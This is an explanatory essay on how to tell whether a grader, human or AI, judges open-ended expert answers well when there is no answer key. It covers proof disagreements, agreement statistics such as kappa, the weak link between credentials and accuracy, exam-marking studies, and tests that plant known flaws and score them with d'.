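# Who can grade open-ended expert answers when there is no answer key

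## What does it mean to grade an answer when there is no answer key?

An open-ended answer is a free-form answer that can be good in more than one way, such as a mathematical proof, a diagnosis with reasons, or a legal memo. A multiple-choice test has an answer key, a list of the responses that examiners decided to accept as correct before grading began, so a machine can score it. Open-ended answers have no such list, so a grader, who may be a person or an AI model, has to read each one and give it a verdict or a score. Universities, bar examiners and journals have long relied on graders, and developers of AI models now do too, because much of what the models produce is free text. It is not obvious how to check whether a grader judges well.

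In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock showed 12 mathematicians, all active researchers, a student's short argument that, for any positive integer n, if n² is divisible by 3 then n is divisible by 3. The student let n² = 3x for some integer x, wrote that n times n equals 3x, and concluded that 3 divides n. Five of the mathematicians said the argument was valid and seven said it was not.

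A grader who checked only the conclusion against a key would give the student full marks, since the theorem is true and the last line states it. The same grader would give full marks to another argument in the same study, which starts with n² as a multiple of 3, immediately writes n = 3m, and so assumes what it set out to prove. All 12 mathematicians rejected that argument. Comparing the whole text with a model answer works no better, because a sound proof can take a different route and share hardly a line with it. For example, a proof can suppose n is not a multiple of 3, write it as 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, square both, and find a remainder of 1 each time when divided by 3.

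The grader has to check whether each step follows. The student's proof depends on the step from "n times n equals 3x" to "3 divides n". This step is valid because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the student never mentions this. One reader will find the fact too familiar to need stating, and another will object that it is the whole content of the theorem.

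Medicine has the same difficulty. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), clinically correct answers can differ in wording, detail, order and terminology, and a single answer can mix correct and incorrect statements. String matching cannot account for these differences or separate the correct statements from the incorrect ones.

### Three ways to lack a key

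Sometimes a correct verdict exists but nobody has established it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890, but it had been invalid all along. When two graders disagree in a case like this, at least one of them is wrong.

In other cases several answers are acceptable, and the only obstacle is that nobody can list them all beforehand. A grader may still reach a definite verdict on any one of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and AI models grade legal answers, covers answers in which the candidate applies law to facts in free prose and no key can list every acceptable text. Examiners often give graders a model solution instead, but grades can still vary widely. *SoK* cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 correctors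 graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. That gap alone does not show whether the correctors made mistakes, differed in strictness or wanted different things from a good answer.

Experts sometimes disagree about the standard itself. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam. Three examiners agreed that the candidate's final answer was correct, but they gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 points. The exam's regulation allots 0 or 1 to a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning. This candidate had omitted a decisive citation, and the regulation does not specify which score range applies in that case. Three AI models also graded the essay and put it in a middle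 category that no examiner had chosen. All six graders had noticed the omission. Someone would have to amend the regulation to settle the disagreement, since rereading the essay would not resolve it.

When mathematicians disagree, it is harder to tell whether their standards differ or some of them made a mistake. Inglis and Alcock considered both explanations for the split verdicts in their study. If some mathematicians had spotted a problem that others missed, they should agree soon after discussing it. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested something close to this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 research mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who had accepted the proof usually kept to their verdict after the researchers presented an objection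 that other mathematicians had raised. The researchers concluded that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

Sticking to a verdict is only weak evidence that it wasn't a mistake, since people also defend their mistakes. But applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians did, and it is hard to explain that difference by mistakes unless applied mathematicians overlook more of what is written in a proof.

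In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. This suggests that mathematicians largely share a standard for typical proofs and disagree mainly about unusual ones. The earlier study doesn't fit this pattern as well, because its 12 mathematicians split seven to five on an ordinary proof by contradiction. Part of the explanation may be that some of them were grading the writing. One rejected the proof because the student had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order.

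A grader also needs to know which quality to grade. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, had 112 mathematicians rate a single textbook proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. The ratings spread widely on all four. Although the proof came from a book of especially beautiful proofs, about 60% of the raters placed it below the midpoint for aesthetics. Mathematicians told only to "score the quality" of a proof could each grade something different.

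The practical trouble is that quite different situations can leave the same scores behind. Suppose 100 graders must pass or fail an answer, and 50 pass it. Perhaps the answer is good and half of them slipped. Perhaps they hold two different standards. Or perhaps all 100 find either verdict reasonable and picked one because the form demanded it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, express this in an equation for each item:

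O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of verdicts that graders would stand by after a careful reading, and a grader may stand by more than one. E gives the probabilities that a lapse of attention changes those verdicts. F gives the probabilities that a grader who finds several options reasonable will choose each one. The researcher sees only O, the distribution of final choices, and many combinations of θ, E and F produce the same O.

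Their remedy is to let graders mark every verdict they find reasonable, which removes F. They tried this on ratings of toxic comments, with five commercial AI models as candidate judges. Common validation methods picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. They assume that E is the same for every grader, which is a fair simplification when comparing a model with a population of raters, but a test of graders has to find out who slips more than others.

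### What a grader can be good at

Many exams give graders a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. A rubric leaves graders less room to apply their own standards, although the Thai essay was a case its rubric did not cover. A rubric also cannot guarantee that the person applying it grades well. A good grader needs several separate qualities, which are easy to mistake for one another.

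Suppose a grader has a pile of 40 proofs, half of them valid. Discrimination is how well the grader's verdicts separate the valid proofs from the invalid ones. A grader who passes all 40 has none. If nobody knows which proofs are valid, discrimination can only mean how much the grader's scores differ between answers, which is a weaker sense of the word. Consistency is giving the same answer the same score on different occasions, which one can check by putting a few of the proofs back into the pile a month later.

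Other properties show up only when a second grader scores the same answers. Agreement is how often different graders give an answer the same score, or how close their scores are. Severity is a grader's stable tendency to score higher or lower than others. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, describes a judge who always scores two points below a colleague. Adding two points to each of this judge's scores makes the two sets comparable, so severity can greatly reduce agreement without doing much harm. In another of Stemler's examples, two judges rate 60 people from 0 to 4 and give the same score only 47% of the time, but their scores correlate at 0.80 because they rank people in much the same order.

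Everyone ultimately wants validity, the degree to which scores track the quality they should measure (this is different from the validity of a proof). None of the other properties guarantees validity. *SoK* notes that grades for legal answers rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Two graders who rewarded only length would each give an essay the same score in May and in October, and they would agree with each other. They would even discriminate in the weak sense of giving long and short essays different scores, but they would fail every short, correct memo.

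Inglis and Aberdein point out that a "spurious consensus" can arise if mathematicians are all wrong in the same way, and Kempe's readers were in roughly that position. Training can also produce such a consensus. Stemler cites a warning in the measurement literature that training judges until they agree may make their ratings less independent and threaten the validity of the scores.

Inconsistent grades are more informative than consistent ones. If an answer deserves one particular score, a grader who gives it different scores on two days was wrong at least once, but one who gives it the same score may have been wrong both times.

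### How much agreement is chance?

Another weakness of agreement is that graders would often agree even if they read nothing. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of the answers and agree on 74% of them, which is above the 70% minimum in a guideline that Stemler cites. Two graders who passed 80% of answers at random would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

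Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the graders could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. The 0.19 comes from 100 answers. Both graders pass 67, both fail 7, and they split on the remaining 26. Each grader fails 20 answers, and the other passes 13 of those, so they mostly disagree about which answers are bad, which matters if the purpose of grading is to catch them.

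Kappa depends heavily on how many answers the graders pass. If agreement stays at 74% but each grader passes half the answers, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.48, which is moderate on a widely used scale (0.41 to 0.60). For this reason, Stemler cautions against comparing kappas from different studies unless their base rates (the shares of answers in each category) are identical. The effect is strongest when nearly everything falls into one category. In one of Stemler's tables, two judges agree on 96% of 80 cases, but kappa works out to only about 0.38 because both judges score almost every case 0.

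Many reports give only the raw agreement rate. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI models on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work and agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had just two equally common outcomes, kappa would be about 0.42. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared error, so the two graders who prefer long essays could still reach a kappa of 1.

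### The circle

The natural way to check a grader's verdicts is to compare them with correct ones. Open-ended answers have no answer key, so the correct verdicts have to come from someone who has judged the answers. That person should be a qualified grader, but establishing that they are qualified also requires correct verdicts.

According to Guerdan and colleagues, evaluators usually validate an AI model as a grader by collecting several human ratings for each item, merging them into one "gold label", and counting how often the model matches it. *GDPval* has an automated grader that agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five points below the experts' agreement with one another. Measuring agreement is useful if the aim is to replace expensive experts with something that behaves like them, but it can't show whether the experts chose the better work.

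People have tried four ways to identify good graders without an answer key. The oldest is to trust credentials, meaning degrees, licences, job titles and years of experience. The second is to plant answers with known flaws among those to be graded, so that at least some verdicts can be checked. The third is to examine each grader's own scores, because someone who cannot tell different answers apart, or who scores the same answer differently at each reading, is unlikely to be grading well, whatever the correct verdicts are. The fourth is to compare graders with one another and ask when their agreement would be hard to explain unless they were right.

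## Do degrees, job titles and experience show who can grade?

People who hire graders often can't do the grading themselves. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that could justify a novice in trusting one of two disagreeing experts more: the arguments they make, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

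Degrees, licences and work experience are ratings by other experts. An examining board awards a degree when it is satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. Goldman therefore treats a credential as a form of agreement with those who award it. If the board is wrong about something, its graduates will probably be wrong about it too, and the certificate will not show the error.

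Several credentials on one CV can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second expert's agreement adds anything to the first's, and the same reasoning works for credentials. Let H be the claim that a candidate can grade legal memos well, X the fact that the candidate has a law degree, and Y the fact that a law firm then made the candidate a partner. Together, X and Y multiply the odds of H by

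P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

Suppose 90% of the applicants who can grade well have the degree, and so do 30% of those who can't. The degree then triples the odds that an applicant can grade well. But if firms promote graduates for bringing in clients, good graders may be no more likely than bad ones to become partners. If 20% of the graduates in each group become partners, partnership multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so it adds no evidence beyond the degree. Goldman calls an expert who follows another in this way a "non-discriminating reflector".

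Goldman thinks that a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes check one without being experts, because a question that is too hard for them at one time can be easy at another. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true, or a mechanic whose repairs keep working, must know something that other people don't.

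A track record of this kind is hard to build in grading. People outside the law will never be able to simply see that a memo deserved 7 points rather than 8. A later test may confirm a diagnosis, but it doesn't confirm the reasons given for it. When Heawood exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof, outsiders still had to take his word for it.

On Goldman's theory, a credential such as a degree can be some evidence of expertise. If a few experts have proved themselves through their track records and they train others, it is reasonable to infer that the trainees have similar knowledge and methods. The strength of this evidence depends on what the teachers proved they could do and how well they pass it on.

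### When only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen asks in which fields this inheritance works. Nguyen trusts the licences of aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. Nguyen calls such a field "obvious" because an average adult can see whether its results succeed. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good results from bad. Nguyen suggests number theory as a likely example, since an outsider cannot tell a good proof from machine-generated nonsense.

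A subtle field may still have links to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a cognitive island. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen cites, thinks that every academic discipline is at least subtle. University deans cannot judge job candidates outside their own field and have to rely on the department. Members of the department often count a candidate's peer-reviewed publications, so they are relying on the judgement of specialists elsewhere.

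On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, people have to use their own abilities to choose experts, so those with poor judgement tend to choose bad experts, who then reinforce it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. For example, a company that mistakes length for quality could sincerely hire graders who write long memos, and those graders would then reinforce its belief that long memos are best.

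Medicine, engineering and law have some outside checks, because patients recover, bridges stand and clients win cases. These successes are evidence that people in the field can do the work, but weaker evidence that a particular engineer can find the mistake in a colleague's report or would give that report the same score next month. Whether credentials predict accurate and consistent grading is an empirical question.

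### Do respected and experienced people get more right?

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether experts with higher status give more accurate answers. They held six workshops with 123 professionals from fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. The participants described their training and experience to one another, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. The researchers could check the answers because the questions came from sources such as official databases and unpublished experiments.

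The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Peer ratings rose with years of experience (correlations from 0.49 to 0.84) and closely matched people's ratings of themselves (0.68 to 0.94). This held even in workshops where most participants didn't know one another and had heard only introductions of about a minute each.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the group discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

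These results don't show that status is worthless. They are compatible with no relationship between status and accuracy, but also with a weak one in which status accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in accuracy. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and the average is about −0.17 before discussion and −0.21 after it. The groups were small, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect. Among 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.444 in either direction to be significant, and one workshop of that size fell just short at −0.441.

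The organisers had also invited people for their relevant training and experience. In two of the workshops every participant had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so qualifications could hardly distinguish between them. A study that includes only people selected this way can't show how many bad graders the selection kept out.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* similarly found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or type of employer among 76 participants in an exercise on managing natural resources. But the 54 who had published at least one technical report or peer-reviewed paper seemed better calibrated than the other 22, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right.

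There is much more evidence on clinicians. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled research from 1970 to 1996 on the judgements of 4,607 clinicians about matters such as diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians with more education and experience were slightly more accurate (d = 0.12). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a d of 0.12 means that a random clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than a random one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. Researchers later pooled studies from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, and found a d of 0.16.

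Many of these studies covered only a limited range of experience. One that compared people with no clinical experience and people with a great deal of it found d = 1.71, which corresponds to about 89% instead of 53%. This is only one study, and its effect was among the largest in the analysis, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, the result fits the idea that people learn most at the beginning and that later years add little.

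Later years of experience might add little because, according to Burgman and colleagues, people learn from feedback only when it is prompt, personal and unambiguous. Experience does improve judgement in weather forecasting, where forecasters find out within days whether they were right. A grader may work for twenty years without getting such feedback, because they never find out the correct verdict.

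People with more experience can perform worse. Choudhry and colleagues (2005), in *The relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care*, reviewed 62 evaluations that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In 32, performance declined with years in practice on every outcome, and in another 13 it declined on some outcomes. Thirteen found no association, and two found that performance rose and then declined. Only two found that performance improved on some or all outcomes with no later decline.

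These counts don't show how large the declines were, or how much of them was due to ageing and how much to outdated training. Either cause would be a problem in a grader, who might mark down an answer for following current practice.

Which credential matters may depend on the task. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* reports accuracy from 73.1% among people with short work experience to 85% among those with a relevant formal qualification. Qualification and self-confidence significantly affected accuracy, but work experience did not. In *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment*, experts judged the quality of a medicinal fruit. Those with longer careers were more accurate, and education made no difference. However, a caption in that paper describes the same result as a link between career length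 and reproducibility rather than accuracy.

### Who marks exams accurately?

Most of these studies test whether experts can reach correct answers themselves. Research on exam marking is more relevant because it tests how people score someone else's answers. British exam boards have usually recruited teachers as markers. According to *Thinking about making the right mark* (2009), researchers became interested in people with less experience partly because the UK was short of experienced examiners in some subjects.

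*Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?* (Royal-Dawson and Baird, 2006) compared the marks given by 57 people with the chief marker's. All 57 had studied English at university, and after the usual training they marked the same 98 papers from a national English test for 14-year-olds. Seventeen were graduates who had never taught or marked, 16 were trainee teachers, 15 were teachers who had never marked for an exam board, and 9 were experienced markers.

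| Markers | Correlation with chief marker, whole test | Shakespeare reading task | Shakespeare writing task | Average difference from chief marker (out of 100) | Same final level as chief marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 7.0 | 59% |
| Trainee teachers | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 6.5 | 61% |
| Teachers | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 6.1 | 63% |
| Experienced markers | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 59% |

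Teaching experience made a significant difference to how well markers' scores correlated with the chief marker's on the two Shakespeare tasks, and through them on the whole test. The graduates ranked pupils less like the chief marker on both tasks, and the trainees did so on the reading task. The correlations did not differ significantly between groups on the short reading questions or on a separate long writing task. Nor did the groups differ significantly in how far their marks were from the chief marker's, or in how often they gave a pupil the same level as the chief marker. The teachers did about as well as the experienced markers throughout, so marking experience had no visible benefit.

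The graduates coped with the long writing task, although it was as open-ended as anything in the test. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the Shakespeare tasks were different because they depended on the curriculum. Teachers know what 14-year-olds have covered in class and what to expect of them. Royal-Dawson and Baird propose that exam boards choose markers for each question by asking whether the marking criteria can list all acceptable answers and how closely the question follows a particular course. If the criteria are exhaustive, a machine or any trained person can mark the question. If they are vague, the marker needs subject knowledge, and if the question also depends heavily on the course, the marker should be a teacher. They developed this scheme to explain their results, and they admit that it may be hard to tell beforehand which questions depend on the curriculum.

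The differences within the groups were larger than those between them. On the Shakespeare reading task, the graduates' correlations with the chief marker ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, and the experienced markers' from 0.82 to 0.89. The best graduate did at least as well as the best experienced marker, but the experienced group had no really weak markers. This may reflect selection rather than experience, because the researchers recruited only experienced markers whose past work was acceptable. Royal-Dawson and Baird point out the same problem in an earlier study that linked years of marking to quality. Exam boards rehire reliable markers and drop poor ones, so long-serving markers would be better on average even if nobody improved.

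The study treated the chief marker's marks as the true ones because the exam's rules recognised no higher authority. It therefore measured agreement with one man, whose marks may not have been right. The teachers may have matched him more closely on Shakespeare because they understood the pupils' answers better, or because they had picked up the same habits in the same profession.

*The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) reports a much larger comparison on GCSE English, an exam pupils take at about 16. In the study, 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other subjects marked 199 part-scripts. The four groups were equally accurate overall. The examiners marked more consistently than the undergraduates but no more consistently than the trainees, and some undergraduates marked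 as well as the best examiners.

Some questions were harder for particular groups to mark reliably, but Meadows and Billington could not predict which ones from surface features such as the maximum mark. This makes it difficult to apply a rule like "teachers for the hard questions". An exam board would need to gather evidence on each type of question by having different people mark it.

Irenka Suto and Rita Nádas, who studied marking at Cambridge Assessment, developed a framework in which an exam board can make marking more accurate by increasing the marker's expertise or by making the question less demanding to mark. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* describes how Greatorex and colleagues (2007) tested a related idea in GCSE mathematics and physics. They compared experienced examiners with graduates in the two subjects who had never taught or examined, before and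 after a meeting to standardise marking. The effect of the meeting depended on whether a question called for complex marking strategies. Training may therefore make up for missing experience on some questions but not others.

Subject knowledge isn't always necessary either. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite a 1998 study of the analytical writing section of a business school admission test, in which lay markers did about as well as experienced ones. In another study they cite, non-specialists reliably marked selected questions in an advanced chemistry exam. Those questions were presumably easy to mark by rule, but a marker would need to know some chemistry to judge an answer with an unexpected line of reasoning.

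Davis (2014) notes that essay raters reportedly become more consistent in their own scoring as they gain experience, but do not necessarily agree more with other raters.

Exam authorities have been slow to act on this research. *Research into marking quality* (2009), a report by QCA, the body then in charge of England's national curriculum, describes a 2007 study by Meadows and Billington that found no justifiable reason to consider examiners' backgrounds when recruiting them. QCA still gave priority that year to qualified teachers who had taught the age group. One reason may be public trust. In 2005 an exam board had to reassure people after newspapers reported that non-teachers were marking parts of a religious studies exam. A credential can help defend a grade to the person who received it, even if it does little to make the grade more accurate.

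### What credentials rule out

An important limit of the marking studies is that any undergraduate can understand nearly all of a teenager's essay. Many of the answers that AI developers want graded are much harder to understand, and graders need to follow an answer to check it.

GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, is a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people with the same level of education in other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

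People who have half an hour and the whole web, and still choose the right answer only slightly more often than by guessing, are unlikely to notice a wrong step in a page of quantum mechanics. Grading an answer is a different task from choosing one, and spotting a mistake may be easier than solving the problem. The best argument for credentials is that they are an easy way to exclude people who couldn't follow the answers. The studies of status and experience don't weaken this argument, because they mostly left such people out.

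The experts still missed about a third of the questions. Their score rises to 74% if we exclude clear mistakes they recognised afterwards, and some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. Even so, people with doctorates in the right field made many errors on questions written by other specialists in that field, which suggests that a credential can rule out hopeless graders but can't identify good ones.

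OpenAI's o1 overtook the experts on the hardest subset of GPQA questions in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90%. The comparison between experts and non-experts is still informative about people working without such models. But questions like these would make a poor unsupervised test for job applicants, since a non-expert could now get most of the answers from a model.

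### How companies choose experts now

Companies such as Mercor recruit specialists to help AI developers train and evaluate their models. An applicant typically uploads a CV and takes a short AI-run interview about their field. For work that requires a doctor or a lawyer, a company can also check the applicant's licence with the body that issued it.

A licence check catches impostors, and an interview may expose an applicant who has exaggerated on a CV. An interviewer also hears the applicant's own arguments. Goldman warns that this evidence needs care, because a quick, smooth reply can be a sign of mastery but can also come from a skilled debater or a well-coached witness. Even an applicant who explains contract law very well might be too lenient to fail a bad memo.

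A company could test its interviews by comparing applicants' interview scores with how accurately they later grade answers with known flaws. It would also have to hire some people with low scores. Otherwise it would see only the people it had selected, just as the exam boards saw only the markers they had kept. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

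## Can a grader be tested on answers whose flaws are already known?

A company can test whether an applicant would fail a bad memo by giving them one to grade. The company has to be sure that the memo is bad, and the simplest way to be sure is to add flaws to a good one.

The test starts with answers whose validity someone has already established through a lot of work. Mathematicians may have studied a proof for decades, or translated it into a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Three specialists may have spent a week on a legal memo. Checking every answer this thoroughly would be impractical, but the author of a test only has to do it once for each item.

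The author then copies each answer and plants one flaw in the copy. In the proof about multiples of 3 that treats 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 separately, the author could delete the second case. Every remaining line would still be correct, but the proof would no longer cover numbers such as 5. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists similar changes to research papers. In one, the researchers raised a "2.25× speed-up" to 2.5× near the start and left the original figure in the results. In another, they changed a statement that an AI model's training and test data did not overlap to say that they did.

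The result is easier to interpret when the answer contains only one flaw. A reader who finds a fatal mistake on the second page has little reason to look for five more, so the number of flaws found can understate how many the reader could have found.

The two versions should also match in every other way, because readers judge the same reasoning differently depending on its conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each reviewed one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower scores, although the methods were the same. If a test's flawed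 answers also had less welcome conclusions than its valid ones, a grader could do well by reacting to the conclusions rather than the flaws.

Next, the author shuffles the intact and altered answers and makes sure no grader sees both versions of the same answer. The graders don't know which answers the author altered, or how many. They give each answer a verdict and explain every rejection, since a grader who rejects the altered proof for being too short has reached the right verdict without finding the flaw. Finally, the author separately counts how many valid answers the grader accepted and how many flawed ones the grader caught.

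### Scoring leniency and discrimination separately

Suppose the test has 50 valid answers and 50 flawed ones. Grader A accepts 45 of the valid answers and rejects 20 of the flawed ones. Grader B accepts 35 of the valid answers and rejects 40 of the flawed ones. A company that looked only at the valid answers would prefer A, who got 90% of them right, to B, who got 70%, even though B caught twice as many flawed answers.

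A grader who accepted everything would get every valid answer right, so neither count means much without the other. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, combines them into one measure of discrimination. It assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of quality, and that the grader accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold. The impressions of valid answers follow one bell curve and those of flawed answers follow another of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d' (pronounced "d prime"):

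d' = z(share of valid answers accepted) − z(share of flawed answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who can't tell valid answers from flawed ones will accept the same share of each and have a d' of 0. For the two graders,

A: d' = z(0.90) − z(0.60) ≈ 1.282 − 0.253 ≈ 1.03

B: d' = z(0.70) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.524 + 0.842 ≈ 1.37

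B discriminates better than A and is also stricter. If A became stricter without discriminating better, A would accept fewer answers of both kinds and its d' would stay the same.

A company may still reasonably prefer A. If 100 of the next 1,000 answers are flawed, A would accept 870 answers, 60 of them flawed (7%), and reject 90 good ones. B would accept 650, 20 of them flawed (3%), and reject 270 good ones. The choice depends on whether accepting a flawed answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. If the company can persuade a grader to be stricter or more lenient, it should hire the one with the higher d' and then adjust the threshold.

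It should first check whether the difference is real. A's catch rate of 40% comes from only 50 flawed answers, so its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The test does establish that B is stricter, since B accepted far fewer answers of both kinds. But the difference in d' is 0.34 with a margin of about 0.80, so A might actually be the better discriminator. The test would need roughly 280 answers of each kind before a difference of this size became statistically significant.

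*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts would notice bad grading, using a measure closely related to d'. Twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed scores that an AI model had given to teaching videos. The researchers had replaced 26 of the scores with scores that were wrong by at least two points on a 1-to-5 scale. They had told the experts that the model could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score. A randomly chosen correct score received more agreement than a randomly chosen planted one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Under the assumptions behind d', this corresponds to a d' of about 1.04, almost the same as grader A's.

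### What journal reviewers caught

In the 1990s, medical journals tested their own reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of the 221 who responded, half found two errors or fewer, 16% found none, and nobody found more than five. In the same year, Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major ones.

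The BMJ later tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Every reviewer received three test papers with known errors, several months apart. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the errors more fully. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, and the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training.

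In the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. The trained reviewers missed roughly two thirds of the errors, and their advantage, at most about one error, was no longer apparent six months after the training.

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. In the trained groups 92% and 84% did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All three test papers contained planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling flawed papers from sound ones or only made them stricter. Stricter reviewers would also reject more papers, and they would probably mention more of the planted errors because they complained about more things. The other two experiments also had no intact papers.

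Averages can also hide large differences between kinds of error. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed its biased randomisation, the most frequently detected error in all three papers. According to Schroter and colleagues, reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. A grader's overall catch rate therefore depends on which errors the test includes.

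*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback at these two journals, covering 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. However, results varied considerably between trials, and the confidence interval was wide. All this research tested brief interventions, and *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* argues that longer and more structured programmes might do better. It also proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would give them the prompt feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks.

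Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on human journal reviewers in 2025 or 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research automation, still reports that human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and that training helped little. Recent experiments of this kind mostly test AI reviewers, and some have a better design. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors into 30 preprints and counted false alarms by also giving the reviewers clean copies.

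### How exam boards monitor markers

In England, exam boards check graders while they work. Markers first learn to apply the mark scheme, the exam's rubric, in a process called standardisation. The checks that follow depend on whether they mark on paper or on screen. According to *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), a post by the exams regulator Ofqual, markers who work on paper send a sample to a team leader very early and may not continue until the team leader approves it. They send another sample about halfway through. A board can stop a marker who fails either check and give the remaining scripts to someone else.

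For on-screen marking, most boards test markers with seeded items, which are answers of known quality. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some real responses and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. *Marking and moderation*, a government guide, says that they also agree on a tolerance, and that the board can stop a marker whose mark for a seed falls outside it. The software puts seeds into each marker's work at intervals. Seeds can show how people ordinarily mark, while a paper sample shows how they mark when they know that someone will check.

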